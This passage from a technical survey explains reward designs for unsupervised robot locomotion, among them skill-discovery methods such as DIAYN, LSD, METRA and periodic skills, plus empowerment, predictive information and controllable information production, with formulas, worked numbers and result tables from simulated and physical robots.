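2. The policy receives the vector along with its sensor readings and uses both to choose actions until the attempt ends.
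3. A second network, the *discriminator*, takes each state the body reaches and estimates how likely each skill is to have produced it.
4. The program rewards the policy for reaching states from which the discriminator identifies the right skill.
5. The program trains the discriminator on the recorded states, using the skills it actually drew as the correct answers.

The discriminator receives states rather than motor commands, because commands with no visible effect should not count as different behaviour. The program also gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. A skill with varied actions stays recognisable only if its states are well separated from those of the other skills.

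The reward is:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With two equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.5, and the rewards using natural logarithms are:

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.61 |
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 0 |
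| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 |

The term −log p(z) is the same for every state, but it matters when attempts can end early. Without it, the reward would never be positive, so the policy could score best by ending each attempt as soon as possible.

### Mutual information

This reward is designed to increase *mutual information*, a measure of how much the state reveals about the skill:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

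H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before anyone sees the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely skills, H(Z) is log 2, or about 0.69. The mutual information is also 0.69 if the state always reveals the skill, because no uncertainty remains, and zero if the state reveals nothing about the skill.

Suppose a robot uses skills A and B equally often, and its knee is bent in 90% of the states that skill A produces and in 10% of those that skill B produces. If the knee is bent, skill A is 90% likely. Observing the knee reduces the uncertainty about which skill is in use from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the mutual information between the skill and the knee's position is about 0.37 nats.

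For a complex body, the program can't calculate the true probability of each skill in every state. It uses the discriminator's estimates instead, which give a lower bound:

I(S; Z) ≥ average of [log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

In the knee example, the average is 0.37, the true value, when the discriminator correctly gives skill A a probability of 0.9. It falls to 0.25 if the discriminator gives only 0.7, and to 0.22 if the discriminator is overconfident and gives 0.99. Errors in the discriminator can only lower the average, so the average is a lower bound on the true value, and training the discriminator brings it closer.

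Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on several simulated bodies. HalfCheetah, a flat body with one front leg and one hind leg, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

### Why a twitch can score as well as a walk

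With two skills, the reward can't exceed 0.69, however different the behaviours are. A robot can earn the maximum by walking five metres to the left with one skill and five metres to the right with the other. It can also earn the maximum by standing still with its knee at 0.30 radians for one skill and 0.32 for the other, if the discriminator can tell them apart. Standing still is much easier to learn, and its states are more predictable.

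Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that DIAYN often settled on such small differences. With continuous skill vectors, the Ant learned to hold different poses instead of walking. On both the Ant and HalfCheetah, DIAYN produced less change between the first and last states of an attempt than random actions did. Longer training also made its skills less useful for jumping hurdles. The Ants that walked in the 2018 experiments had a fixed set of separate skills, so the results don't directly conflict, but they show that DIAYN doesn't reliably teach an agent to travel.

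### Using only the body's position

One remedy is to give the discriminator only the body's position. The agent then gets no reward for bending a knee unless that helps to move the body. This improved the result in one experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, in which the Ant had to visit five points in order.

*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) introduced a related method, DADS, and also used position in this way. DADS trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the skill vector, rather than to guess the skill from the state. It rewards movements that are predictable for a given skill but differ between skills. Curiosity based on prediction error has nearly the opposite effect. DADS discouraged HalfCheetah from doing flips because the landings were less predictable.

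A later version of DADS ran on D'Kitty, a physical four-legged robot. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a three-day experiment with 20 hours of training, including maintenance, and about 300,000 samples. In the first hour, the robot learned to stay upright, so its attempts lasted longer. For the next few hours, it moved fairly randomly and earned little reward because its movements did not yet depend much on the skill vector. It eventually learned to travel in different directions and used different gaits for two of them. A harness and cables restricted its movement somewhat.

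Minitaur learned to walk forward from a task reward in about a tenth of that time. The robots and methods differed, and D'Kitty also had the broader task of learning several ways to move.

Restricting the discriminator to the robot's position encourages travel without specifying a direction, speed or gait. Park and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which readings to use, and that the robot may then neglect skills other than locomotion. The robot also has little incentive to travel far, because the discriminator can already distinguish a skill that always ends ten centimetres to the left from one that always ends ten centimetres to the right. In tests, the Ant travelled less far with this version of DIAYN than with the method Park and colleagues proposed.

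### Rewarding distance as well as difference

Their method, LSD, treats the skill vector as a direction. The program trains an *encoder*, φ, a network that converts each state into a point in the same space as the skill vectors. The reward is how far this point moves in the direction of the skill vector:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

On its own, this reward would be easy to exploit, because the encoder could turn a tiny movement into a huge distance. LSD therefore adds a limit for every pair of states x and y:

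|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |x − y|

Two states can't be further apart in skill space than they are in the robot's sensor readings. If the skill vector has length 1, changing a knee angle by 0.02 earns at most 0.02, while moving the body by 5 earns up to 5. (The program first rescales the readings so that angles and distances are comparable.)

The total reward for an attempt depends only on the difference between the first and last states. This favours locomotion because the leg joints return to the same angles in each gait cycle, so their contributions cancel out, while the body's position keeps changing. Park and colleagues found that the Ant's encoder depended mainly on position and had almost no correlation with the leg joints.

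LSD trained the Ant to travel far in almost every direction and a simulated humanoid to walk or run, without restricting the encoder to position. The agent's readings still had to include its position, which the curious humanoid's did not. Given 16 separate skills to learn, the Ant learned five ways to travel, six ways to rotate, three poses and two flips.

Distance between readings is less useful when the readings are camera images, because the pixels can change a lot without the body moving far. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept the same reward but measured the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. In practice, the encoder must place states that are one time step apart at most 1 apart in skill space, so the body can move far in skill space only by reaching a state many steps away.

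Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and only METRA discovered varied locomotion from camera images for both a four-legged body and a humanoid. They coloured the floor so that the images showed where the body was. Curiosity methods mostly produced chaotic movements and did not fully explore the Ant's surroundings, even with ordinary sensor readings instead of images. A body with many joints can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

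### Matching a distance instead of maximising it

LSD and METRA always give more reward for moving further, so nearly all their skills are fast. Fast, aggressive movements can damage a real robot, and they make it hard to stop at a target. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, addressed this by making the length of the skill vector matter as well as its direction. Their reward is:

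e = |N · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z|²

r = 1 / (1 + σe)

N is the number of time steps in an attempt, 300 in their experiments, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error e grows. The reward is highest when the robot moves through skill space at the speed that would cover the skill vector's length in exactly one attempt. They kept LSD's limit on distances.

For example, take a skill vector of length 10 and set σ to 0.01 for illustration. If the robot moves in the right direction, the two kinds of reward compare as follows:

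| Movement in skill space per time step | LSD and METRA reward | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.033 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.167 | 1.67 | 0.06 |

The LSD and METRA reward is highest for the fastest movement. The matching reward is highest for the middle one, since 300 × 0.033 is about 10. For a skill vector of length 50, the longest that Atanassov and colleagues used, the fastest movement would be the best match.

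The limit on distances does not guarantee that a short skill vector produces slow walking, because the robot could travel a long way while its encoded point moved only a little. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge this but say it caused no problem in practice because the regularisation terms discouraged unnecessary movement. The range of speeds therefore depends on those terms as well as on the matching reward.

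Researchers trained a simulated ANYmal robot with LSD, METRA and their own new method, and ran 1,000 attempts with each, using randomly drawn skill vectors. With LSD and METRA, the robot moved fast for nearly every vector, while the new method produced a much more even spread of speeds. Its longest journeys were as long as those of the other two, but it took longer to train because it had to learn both direction and distance.

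Atanassov and colleagues also tested three skill-discovery methods without the recorded movements or previously trained policy that these methods normally rely on. Two used discriminators or encoders that could distinguish skills by joint positions, and their skills moved the robot little. When one of these two was restricted to the robot's position, each skill still covered less than a metre.

### Reaching targets without a task reward

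After training, an operator can use the skills to send the robot to a chosen place. The program encodes the robot's present state and a copy of that state with the position changed to the target. The difference between the two points becomes the skill vector:

z = φ(target state) − φ(present state)

The program recalculates this vector at every time step. The vector shortens as the robot approaches the target, so the robot slows down and stops. In simulation, a robot trained with LSD repeatedly overshot its targets because it had few slow skills. A robot trained with METRA also overshot in one test and eventually fell over.

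Atanassov and colleagues then ran their policy on a physical ANYmal, which reached two targets in succession and stopped at each. The policy had never received a reward for reaching a target, and people supplied the targets after training. The robot's own software estimated its position. With a third number in the skill vector, a simulated robot could also face a chosen direction when it arrived.

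### The terms they kept

The policy did receive other rewards. Atanassov and colleagues added nine regularisation terms, based on those that Rudin and colleagues had used:

| Term | What it encourages | Size of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Keeping the trunk, thighs and shanks clear of contact | 30 |
| Foot air time | Swings longer than 0.5 seconds | 10 |
| Orientation | A level trunk | 10 |
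| Joint speed | Staying within the joints' speed limits | 10 |
| Body height | A trunk 0.6 metres above the ground | 5 |
| Joint position | Angles close to a standing pose | 2 |
| Change in commands | Smooth commands | 0.05 |
| Energy | Low energy use | 0.001 |
| Joint acceleration | Smooth joint movement | 0.00000025 |

The weights can't be compared directly because the terms use different units. Although no term rewards forward speed or reaching a place, those for air time, height, orientation and joint position describe how the robot should stand or step. Kordos and colleagues found that rules about foot contact can change the gait.

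To find out how much the skills depended on this help, Atanassov and colleagues trained three reduced versions in simulation:

| Training set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Skill reward only | The robot fell down and rolled around |
| Skill reward, with attempts ending when the body touched the ground | The robot learned to travel well |
| The same, plus a reward for keeping hips and shanks off the ground | Much better, but less stable and with shorter journeys than the full method |
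| Full method | The most stable movement and the longest journeys |

They conclude that the regularisation terms are not crucial for discovering locomotion, but are necessary for using it on the real robot. The second version supports this, but in the first version the skill reward alone was not enough on this robot, which began walking only when a person added a termination condition. The rule about tilting helped the curious humanoid to balance in a similar way.

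Atanassov and colleagues suggest that a fallen ANYmal rarely discovers how to stand up, so it gets stuck practising what it can do on the ground. They also report that METRA, which has no bonus for staying upright, tends to produce rolling, and ANYmal's shape prevents it from travelling that way.

### Skills that differ in rhythm

LSD, METRA and the matching method distinguish skills mainly by where the body goes. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a policy to repeat its movements at different rates. The policy receives a number L as an extra input and should repeat its movement every 2L time steps.

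The encoder places the body's states around a circle of diameter L, with states that are L time steps apart on opposite sides. The ideal distance between one state and the next is L · sin(π / 2L), and the reward is:

r = exp(−κ · (d − L · sin(π / 2L))²)

Here d is the actual distance between the two encoded states, and κ sets how strictly the program penalises errors. The ideal distance is about 1.56 for L = 10 and 1.57 for L = 20. The circle for L = 20 has twice the circumference, so at nearly the same distance per step it takes twice as long to complete. With L = 20, the simulated Ant repeated its movements every 40 time steps, or about five times in a 200-step attempt.

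The program finds a suitable range of rhythms by itself. If the policy earns more than 90% of the possible reward at the fastest or slowest rhythm, the program extends the range in that direction. If the reward later falls below 40%, the program narrows the range.

An agent can move in a regular rhythm without going anywhere, so Park and colleagues added a reward for forward speed to their own method and to the ones they compared it with. They then tested the skills on hurdles and changing surfaces. Their method scored highest on all four tests. On the HalfCheetah hurdle course, for example, it averaged 3.8, compared with 1.9 for METRA. However, some results varied widely between runs.

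They also combined the rhythm reward with METRA, with no reward for speed. Simply adding the two rewards failed, because METRA favoured fast movement and every skill ended up with the same short rhythm. When they gave each encoder the other method's skill input, the policy learned to vary direction and rhythm separately. They ran these experiments only in simulation. As with the tendon-driven leg, people had already decided that the movement should repeat.

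### Three discriminators instead of one

Rewards based on guessing the skill have also improved. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree A1 on 100 skills using three discriminators. One guesses the skill from the body's speed and rate of turning, another from the direction of gravity, and the third from the angles and speeds of the joints. The reward is the average of their scores.

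This reduces the reward for standing still. With 100 skills, a perfect guess gives a reward of log 100, or about 4.6. If the robot just holds a different pose for each skill, its speed is always zero, so the first discriminator can do no better than chance and adds nothing to the reward. Even if the other two guess perfectly, the average is about 3.1.

Cui and colleagues compared this design with single discriminators in simulation. They divided each measure of speed, turning and tilt into 50 ranges and counted how many ranges the robot's skills reached:

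| What the discriminators received | Average share of ranges reached |
|---|---|
| One: speed and turning | 42.9% |
| One: speed, turning and gravity | 49.6% |
| One: all readings | 22.2% |
| Three, with separate readings | 58.7% |

The single discriminator with all the readings earned reward fastest, but most of its skills were stationary poses. Those poses score low on the measure of variety because it does not count joint angles. The three-discriminator design reached 18.3% more ranges than the best single-discriminator design.

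The learned skills also worked on a physical A1 robot. The reward penalised vertical movement, rocking, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt commands and collisions, but not deviations from a chosen height or foot timing. People still chose how to divide the readings between the discriminators, which gave body movement its own share of the reward.

### Varied skills as a way to explore

A robot can also use skill discovery to find a solution to a specific task. Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, trained an A1 to leap across gaps, climb onto platforms and crawl under obstacles. The total reward was:

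r = task reward + λ × skill reward

The task reward mainly encouraged forward speed and staying upright, and the skill reward came from METRA. During training, the program increased λ when the skill reward changed the policy in a direction that also improved the task reward, and reduced it when the two rewards conflicted.

In simulation, the robot learned all three tasks with this combination. Training on the skill reward alone failed, even when the program also supplied the robot's forward position. Training on the task reward alone was less successful than the combination, as was random network distillation, the curiosity method that failed in the *APEX* climbing experiment. Rho and colleagues suggest that random network distillation encourages small departures from familiar states, whereas different skills let the robot try whole strategies. At one stage of the leaping task, for example,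 some skill vectors produced a powerful jump and others a weak one.

Once one strategy succeeded, the others became more like it, and much of the variety that had helped the robot find a solution disappeared by the end of training. On the leaping task, the share of randomly chosen skill vectors that succeeded rose from 43% after 3,000 training rounds to 97% after 10,000. The share rose from 31% to 65% for climbing and from 20% to 60% for crawling.

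The physical A1 leaped a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 centimetres above the ground. A motion-capture system measured its position and speed. Rho and colleagues had decided that skills should vary in body height for climbing and crawling, and in forward speed for leaping. They call this choice a limitation because someone has to know which kind of variation is likely to help.

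### A humanoid that also learns from people

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) argues that unsupervised exploration is unlikely to produce useful experience when a body is complex and unstable. Its method therefore also trains a simulated humanoid to move like people in recorded motion data.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies a related method to a physical Unitree G1. Its policy takes a vector that can represent a movement to copy, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise. One network summarises which states the policy will reach with a given vector, and another summarises the states themselves. The program uses both summaries to calculate a vector for a new request without retraining the policy.

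The researchers call this unsupervised because the policy does not train on a particular task. But *BFM-Zero* also guides learning with recorded human movements adapted to the robot's body, and it adds regularisation terms and randomised physics for use on the real robot. The recordings have no task labels, but they show how people stand, walk and recover their balance. ANYmal and the A1 learned without such examples in the skill-discovery experiments, so their gaits are better evidence of what a reward for variety can produce.

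## Drives based on the body's own dynamics

Rewards for curiosity and skill variety depend on how well a second network predicts or guesses something. Other drives depend on how the body responds to action. A robot lying on the floor can wave its legs without changing much else, but when it stands upright, a small push at the ankle can decide which way it falls. A reward that measures how much actions affect the body's later motion can therefore favour standing without a term for height, balance or legs. Several of these drives have led simulated bodies to balance. There is less evidence that they produce walking, and researchers usually added something else to help.

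### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will sense later:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here, I is mutual information, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions in state s, so empowerment is the most information the next state could give about the action. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an effect counts toward empowerment only if the agent can sense it.

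Suppose a robot can push left, push right or do nothing. If each command leads to a different sensor reading, the robot's empowerment is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. If two of the commands lead to the same reading, empowerment falls to log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and if all three do, it is zero. The robot doesn't have to use the commands, because empowerment measures what the robot could do.

Researchers often measure how much a sequence of actions can affect the state several steps later. This measure favours balancing because two slightly different pushes can send an upright pendulum in opposite directions, and gravity then widens the gap. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity pulls it back after either push. The upright pendulum can therefore reach more states under control than the hanging one, according to *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017).

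Empowerment is hard to calculate because the program has to consider every possible action. Early methods worked only for small worlds with separate, countable states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extended the calculation to continuous states and learned models of the world, but still divided the actions into a limited set. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, removed that restriction with a network that guesses which action led from one state to the next. The average of the following quantity gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

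log q(a | s, s′) − log ω(a | s)

This is DIAYN's reward with the action in place of the skill. Here q is the probability the network assigns to the correct action, and ω is the probability of choosing that action. Karl and colleagues then trained a separate policy to reach states with high empowerment. They report that empowerment is highest for a pole when upright and for a two-legged body when standing.

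Empowerment explains standing better than walking, because this reward does little to make a robot leave its most empowered posture once it has reached it.

### Predictive information

Predictive information measures how much past sensor readings reveal about future ones. Programs usually compare only two successive readings:

I(S′; S) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

This is the mutual information between the two readings, where H again means uncertainty. For a joint with four possible positions, three kinds of movement score as follows:

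| Movement | Uncertainty about the next position | Uncertainty given the present position | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumping at random | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Cycling through all four positions in order | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The regular cycle scores highest, which suggests why this drive might produce something like a gait. However, a cycle can score well without moving the body anywhere.

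In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) tested the drive on simulated chains of two-wheeled robots. The robots were physically connected, but their controllers could not communicate. The chains moved with more coordination when each wheel had its own controller than when each robot had one controller for both wheels.

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, used more complicated bodies. They measured predictive information over a short window of time, so that it could keep changing as the robot's behaviour changed. For a system with one variable and a window of two steps, their measure is:

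½ ln(1 + L²)

L is the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in one step, including the controller's response to it. Raising L makes the robot amplify small movements, so its current behaviour tends to become unstable and give way to another.

One of the robots that Martius and colleagues simulated, the Armband, is a flexible ring with 18 joints and no legs. A separate one-neuron controller moves each joint. With fixed controllers, the ring hardly travelled. When the program adjusted the controllers quickly enough, the ring rolled along, climbed over obstacles and reversed at walls. It stopped when the researchers turned the adjustments off.

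They also tested a humanoid with 17 joints in four settings: on flat ground, hanging from an elastic rope, holding a high bar, and in a narrow pit. It developed varied, coordinated movements that depended on its surroundings, but they do not report that it walked.

A test on a six-legged body suggests that predictive information works better as an aid than as the only reward. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, multiplied it by a reward for forward speed. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of five mixtures:

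| Weight on forward speed | Weight on predictive information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 25% | 100% or 75% | Little forward speed |
| 50% | 50% | Good speed, but slow to improve |
| 75% | 25% | The highest speeds |
| 100% | 0% | Some fast runs, but more than half made little progress |

Montúfar and colleagues suggest that predictive information helped the policy escape poor solutions by keeping all the joints active and coordinated. They also cite one earlier study in which the drive helped at first but led to weaker final performance, and another in which it gave no substantial benefit.

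### Keeping many movements available

A robot can also receive reward for varied movement without having to make the results predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents try to use as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. The reward at each step is:

r = −α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a)

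The first term is large when the policy chooses an action it rarely chooses in that state. The second is large when the action has an unlikely result. The numbers α and β set how much each term counts.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and a robot chooses among four commands with equal probability. Its reward is log 4, or about 1.39, at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 139 if the robot can continue forever. A fall that ends the attempt reduces all later rewards to zero, while choosing equally between two commands for one step lowers that step's reward by only 0.69. The robot therefore collects more reward by briefly giving up some variety to avoid a fall.

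Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged body with these values of α and β. They used Soft Actor-Critic with the task reward set to zero, so the only reward was the method's usual bonus for varied actions. The body learned to stay upright and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. A comparison policy that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive survived about as long but mostly remained in place.

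An attempt ended if the torso touched the ground or rose too high. This rule was essential because, if every command is available in every posture and nothing ends the attempt, choosing commands at random earns the most reward. With the rule in place, the policy had to learn which movements would let the body keep moving. The reward did not favour a regular gait, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report the body's path and speed but not the timing of its steps.

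In another test, the body had to reach food before it ran out of energy. It went straight to the food, then wandered away in different directions. The formula has no reward for eating, but running out of energy would have ended the attempt.

They also compared this drive with empowerment on a cart that balances a pole. With empowerment, the pole stayed near upright and the cart made small corrections. With the new drive, the pole swung from side to side within the permitted 36 degrees, which they call dancing.

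### A learning rule without a reward

Some simulated robots have crawled without any reward to maximise. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, connected a robot's joint sensors directly to its motors through one layer of adjustable weights. Their rule strengthens a connection when a change at one sensor is followed by a change that the corresponding motor could have caused:

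τ × (rate of change of C) = (estimated motor change) × (earlier sensor change) − C

C is the weight of the connection, and τ sets how quickly it changes. The last term makes old connections fade. The program estimates the motor change from the robot's latest movement with an *inverse model*, which works backwards from a movement to the command that could have caused it. For the humanoid, this model matches each joint sensor to the motor at the same joint.

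Suppose the left hip swings forward and the right hip then swings back. The product of the two changes is negative, so the rule lowers the weight between them. The next time the left hip is forward, this connection pushes the right hip back. Gravity, the floor or an obstacle can start such a pattern because the rule responds to the actual movement, not just the command.

The program also rescales the weights to keep the robot active. The movement dies out if the overall gain is too low and becomes chaotic if it is too high. Der and Martius set the gain and τ by hand.

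In a test of the rule, a simulated humanoid with 18 motors started upright, fell face down and went through a series of movements before it began to crawl forwards. Its shape made crawling backwards harder, and it crawled lower when its arms were weaker. The program used no random commands, so the variety of movements came from the rule and the body's contact with the ground.

A six-legged robot usually swayed or jumped on the spot because it was almost symmetrical from front to back. To get it to walk, Der and Martius added delayed sensor readings and designed the inverse model by hand to favour certain relationships between the legs. In one version, the only coordination they specified was that neighbouring legs on the same side should move in opposite directions. The robot started walking within seconds and developed several gaits, including the tripod gait common in insects.

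The rule of Der and Martius adjusts the connections continuously as the robot moves, without a reward, an estimate of future success or separate attempts. Reinforcement learning can penalize a step that leads to a later fall, but this rule does not favor standing over crawling or falling. It is therefore better evidence that coordinated movement can arise without a goal than that a robot can learn a particular kind of walking.

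### Rewarding instability

Shah and Tiomkin (2026) proposed the most recent of these drives, Controllable Information Production (CIP), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*. CIP rewards an agent for staying where small disturbances would grow quickly if the agent did not correct them, so standing upright is valuable because it is unstable.

CIP is the sum of the positive *Lyapunov exponents*. These exponents measure the average rate at which small disturbances grow or shrink in each direction, and are positive when the disturbances grow. For a falling pendulum whose lean doubles every fifth of a second, the exponent is about 3.5 per second, so CIP is also about 3.5 per second. A pendulum hanging at rest has no positive exponent, so its CIP is zero.

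The calculation assumes that the motor commands do not respond to the disturbance. Otherwise, a robot would lose reward by balancing well, because its corrections would stop the disturbance from growing.

Shah and Tiomkin first used CIP without training a policy. Before each move, a planning program tried sequences of commands in a simulator, looking 128 to 512 steps ahead. It tried 512 to 2,048 sequences per round and ran ten rounds per move for two of the four test bodies. It then carried out the first command of the best sequence and planned again. This required a lot of computing. The program also calculated CIP backwards from the end of each sequence, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward after every step.

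### The reward at each step

Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, solved this problem in October 2026 with a version that runs forwards in time, called F-CIP. The reward is:

r = ln det(S + FᵀF)

After each step, the program updates S:

S_new = I − F(S + FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ

F is a table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, that gives the effect of a small change in each part of the present state on each part of the next state. One entry might give the effect of the trunk's tilt now on its tilt one step later. Fᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The determinant, det, is a single number that reflects how much a table expands or shrinks a volume. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any table it multiplies unchanged, and S starts equal to I.

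If many copies of the robot received the same motor commands but slightly different random nudges at every step, they would gradually spread apart. S is the inverse of their spread. The reward measures how much the spread has grown during the latest step.

With only one variable, F is an ordinary number, f, and the formulas become:

r = ln(S + f²)

S_new = S / (S + f²)

The following table compares a posture in which disturbances shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step with one in which they grow by a factor of 1.2:

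| Step | S for f = 0.8 | Reward for f = 0.8 | S for f = 1.2 | Reward for f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Long run | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

When f is 0.8, old disturbances fade as new ones arrive, so the spread stops growing and the reward falls to zero. When f is 1.2, the spread keeps growing and the reward settles at ln(1.2²), or about 0.36 per step.

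This is why the reward favors standing upright. At 50 steps a second, a lean that doubles every fifth of a second grows by a factor of about 1.07 per step, which gives a long-run reward of about 0.14 per step. A pendulum hanging at rest gives none. To keep getting this reward, the policy has to hold the body near the point where it would otherwise fall.

For a body with many variables, the long-run reward adds up the growth in every unstable direction. Half the average reward per second equals CIP. Because the reward depends on S, the policy needs S as an extra input. For a body described by 40 numbers, S would add another 820.

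### Standing up without a task reward

Both studies tested three kinds of pendulum and the "gibbon", a flat, humanoid-like body whose feet are attached to fixed points. Each body started hanging down and had to swing itself upright and stay there. The scores below are the average height of the pendulum's tip or the gibbon's head near the end of each attempt, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright. The first two columns of scores come from the January study and the others from the October study.

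| Body | CIP with planning | Empowerment | F-CIP with PPO | DIAYN | Prediction-error curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gibbon | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

CIP and F-CIP made all four bodies stand up without a task reward. In the October study, the gibbon had some help because half of its training attempts began near the upright position. In January, the planning program had raised it from a hanging position without this help.

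The comparisons with other drives are less informative. Height is a natural test for CIP, but DIAYN and curiosity reward different things, as Shah and Tiomkin acknowledge. Their empowerment program also relied on an approximation and used a different planning method from CIP. The set-up can greatly affect scores. Curiosity scored 0.51 on the gibbon in January but 0.05 in October, when the joints, motors and starting positions were different.

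CIP does not always lead to standing. When Shah and Tiomkin used it to control a ball in a box, the ball stayed away from the walls. Collisions with the walls absorbed energy and made disturbances grow more slowly.

### Running and hopping

F-CIP made bodies stand but did not drive them to travel, so Shah and colleagues added a reward for forward speed to produce running and hopping. They used two simulated bodies, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, which can move only forwards, backwards, up and down.

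They first trained each policy on F-CIP alone so that it learned to stay upright, then gradually added the speed reward to F-CIP. For comparison, they trained other policies on the speed reward alone or on a full hand-designed reward that also encouraged an upright posture. The task return in the table is each policy's score under that full reward, and the ± figures are the spread across ten evaluations.

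| Body and training reward | Task return | Forward speed (m/s) | Torso height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: F-CIP and speed | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 4.53 ± 0.11 | 1.19 ± 0.04 |
| Walker: speed alone | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 4.41 ± 0.22 | 0.46 ± 0.10 |
| Walker: full reward | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 6.07 ± 0.33 | 1.13 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper: F-CIP and speed | 0.39 ± 0.38 | 1.47 ± 0.33 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Hopper: speed alone | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.03 |
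| Hopper: full reward | 0.52 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.23 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

When rewarded only for speed, the walker scooted along the ground. Adding F-CIP made it run upright but only slightly faster. With F-CIP, its task return was about three-quarters of what it achieved with the full reward.

The hopper's scores varied so much because the full reward is zero when the torso is below a certain height. According to Shah and colleagues, the hopper stayed upright in all ten evaluations, but in some it crouched too low to score. It also travelled about 40% faster than the hopper trained on the full reward. They suggest that the height limit was too strict, which is plausible, but the average return of 0.39 is still a poor predictor of any single run's score.

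They also tried training on curiosity, DIAYN or two other drives before introducing the speed reward. All of these policies scooted, with returns of no more than 0.10 on the walker and zero on the hopper. But they dropped those drives once they introduced the speed reward and kept F-CIP throughout, so the results don't show how much of F-CIP's advantage came from the drive itself and how much from continuing to use it.

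### Spinning, thrashing and damping

Motion can also be a source of instability, so a pendulum can earn a high F-CIP reward by spinning freely, and the hopper could earn one by thrashing about. Shah and colleagues compare this to curiosity's noisy-TV problem. Despite the word "controllable" in its name, the reward measures how quickly disturbances grow, not whether the policy can control them.

They dealt with the problem by adding damping to the simulated bodies' joints, which resists movement more strongly the faster a joint moves. This made fast spinning and thrashing less rewarding while leaving the upright posture unstable. They set the damping to 3.5 for the triple pendulum, 5.0 for the gibbon and 1.0 for the hopper and walker. They acknowledge that this changes the environment and does not fix the reward.

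Another limitation is that the program needs the derivatives in F at every step. Some simulators can supply them, but the physical world does not. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating them with a learned forward model, although they have not tested this. S also becomes large for complex bodies, since doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples its size. All the results so far come from simulation.

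### Who selects the variables

Shah and Tiomkin argue that CIP avoids a weakness of drives based on mutual information, which is that a designer must choose the variables. The skill-discovery experiments support this criticism, because which readings the discriminator received often determined whether the agent travelled or just held different poses.

CIP uses the simulator's full state, so nobody has to decide whether position matters more than joint angles. Shah and Tiomkin also prove that giving the variables different positive weights, for example by measuring a joint in degrees instead of radians, does not change the long-run result. Their claim is correct in this narrow sense.

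People still influence the agent's reward in other ways. They choose what the simulated world contains, and the formula counts instability anywhere in it. If the world included a loose chain that the robot could shake, the chain's movements could add to the reward. In the January study, the planning program also subtracted a penalty for strong motor commands, with a weight of 0 for the two simplest bodies, 2.5 for the triple pendulum and 9 for the gibbon.

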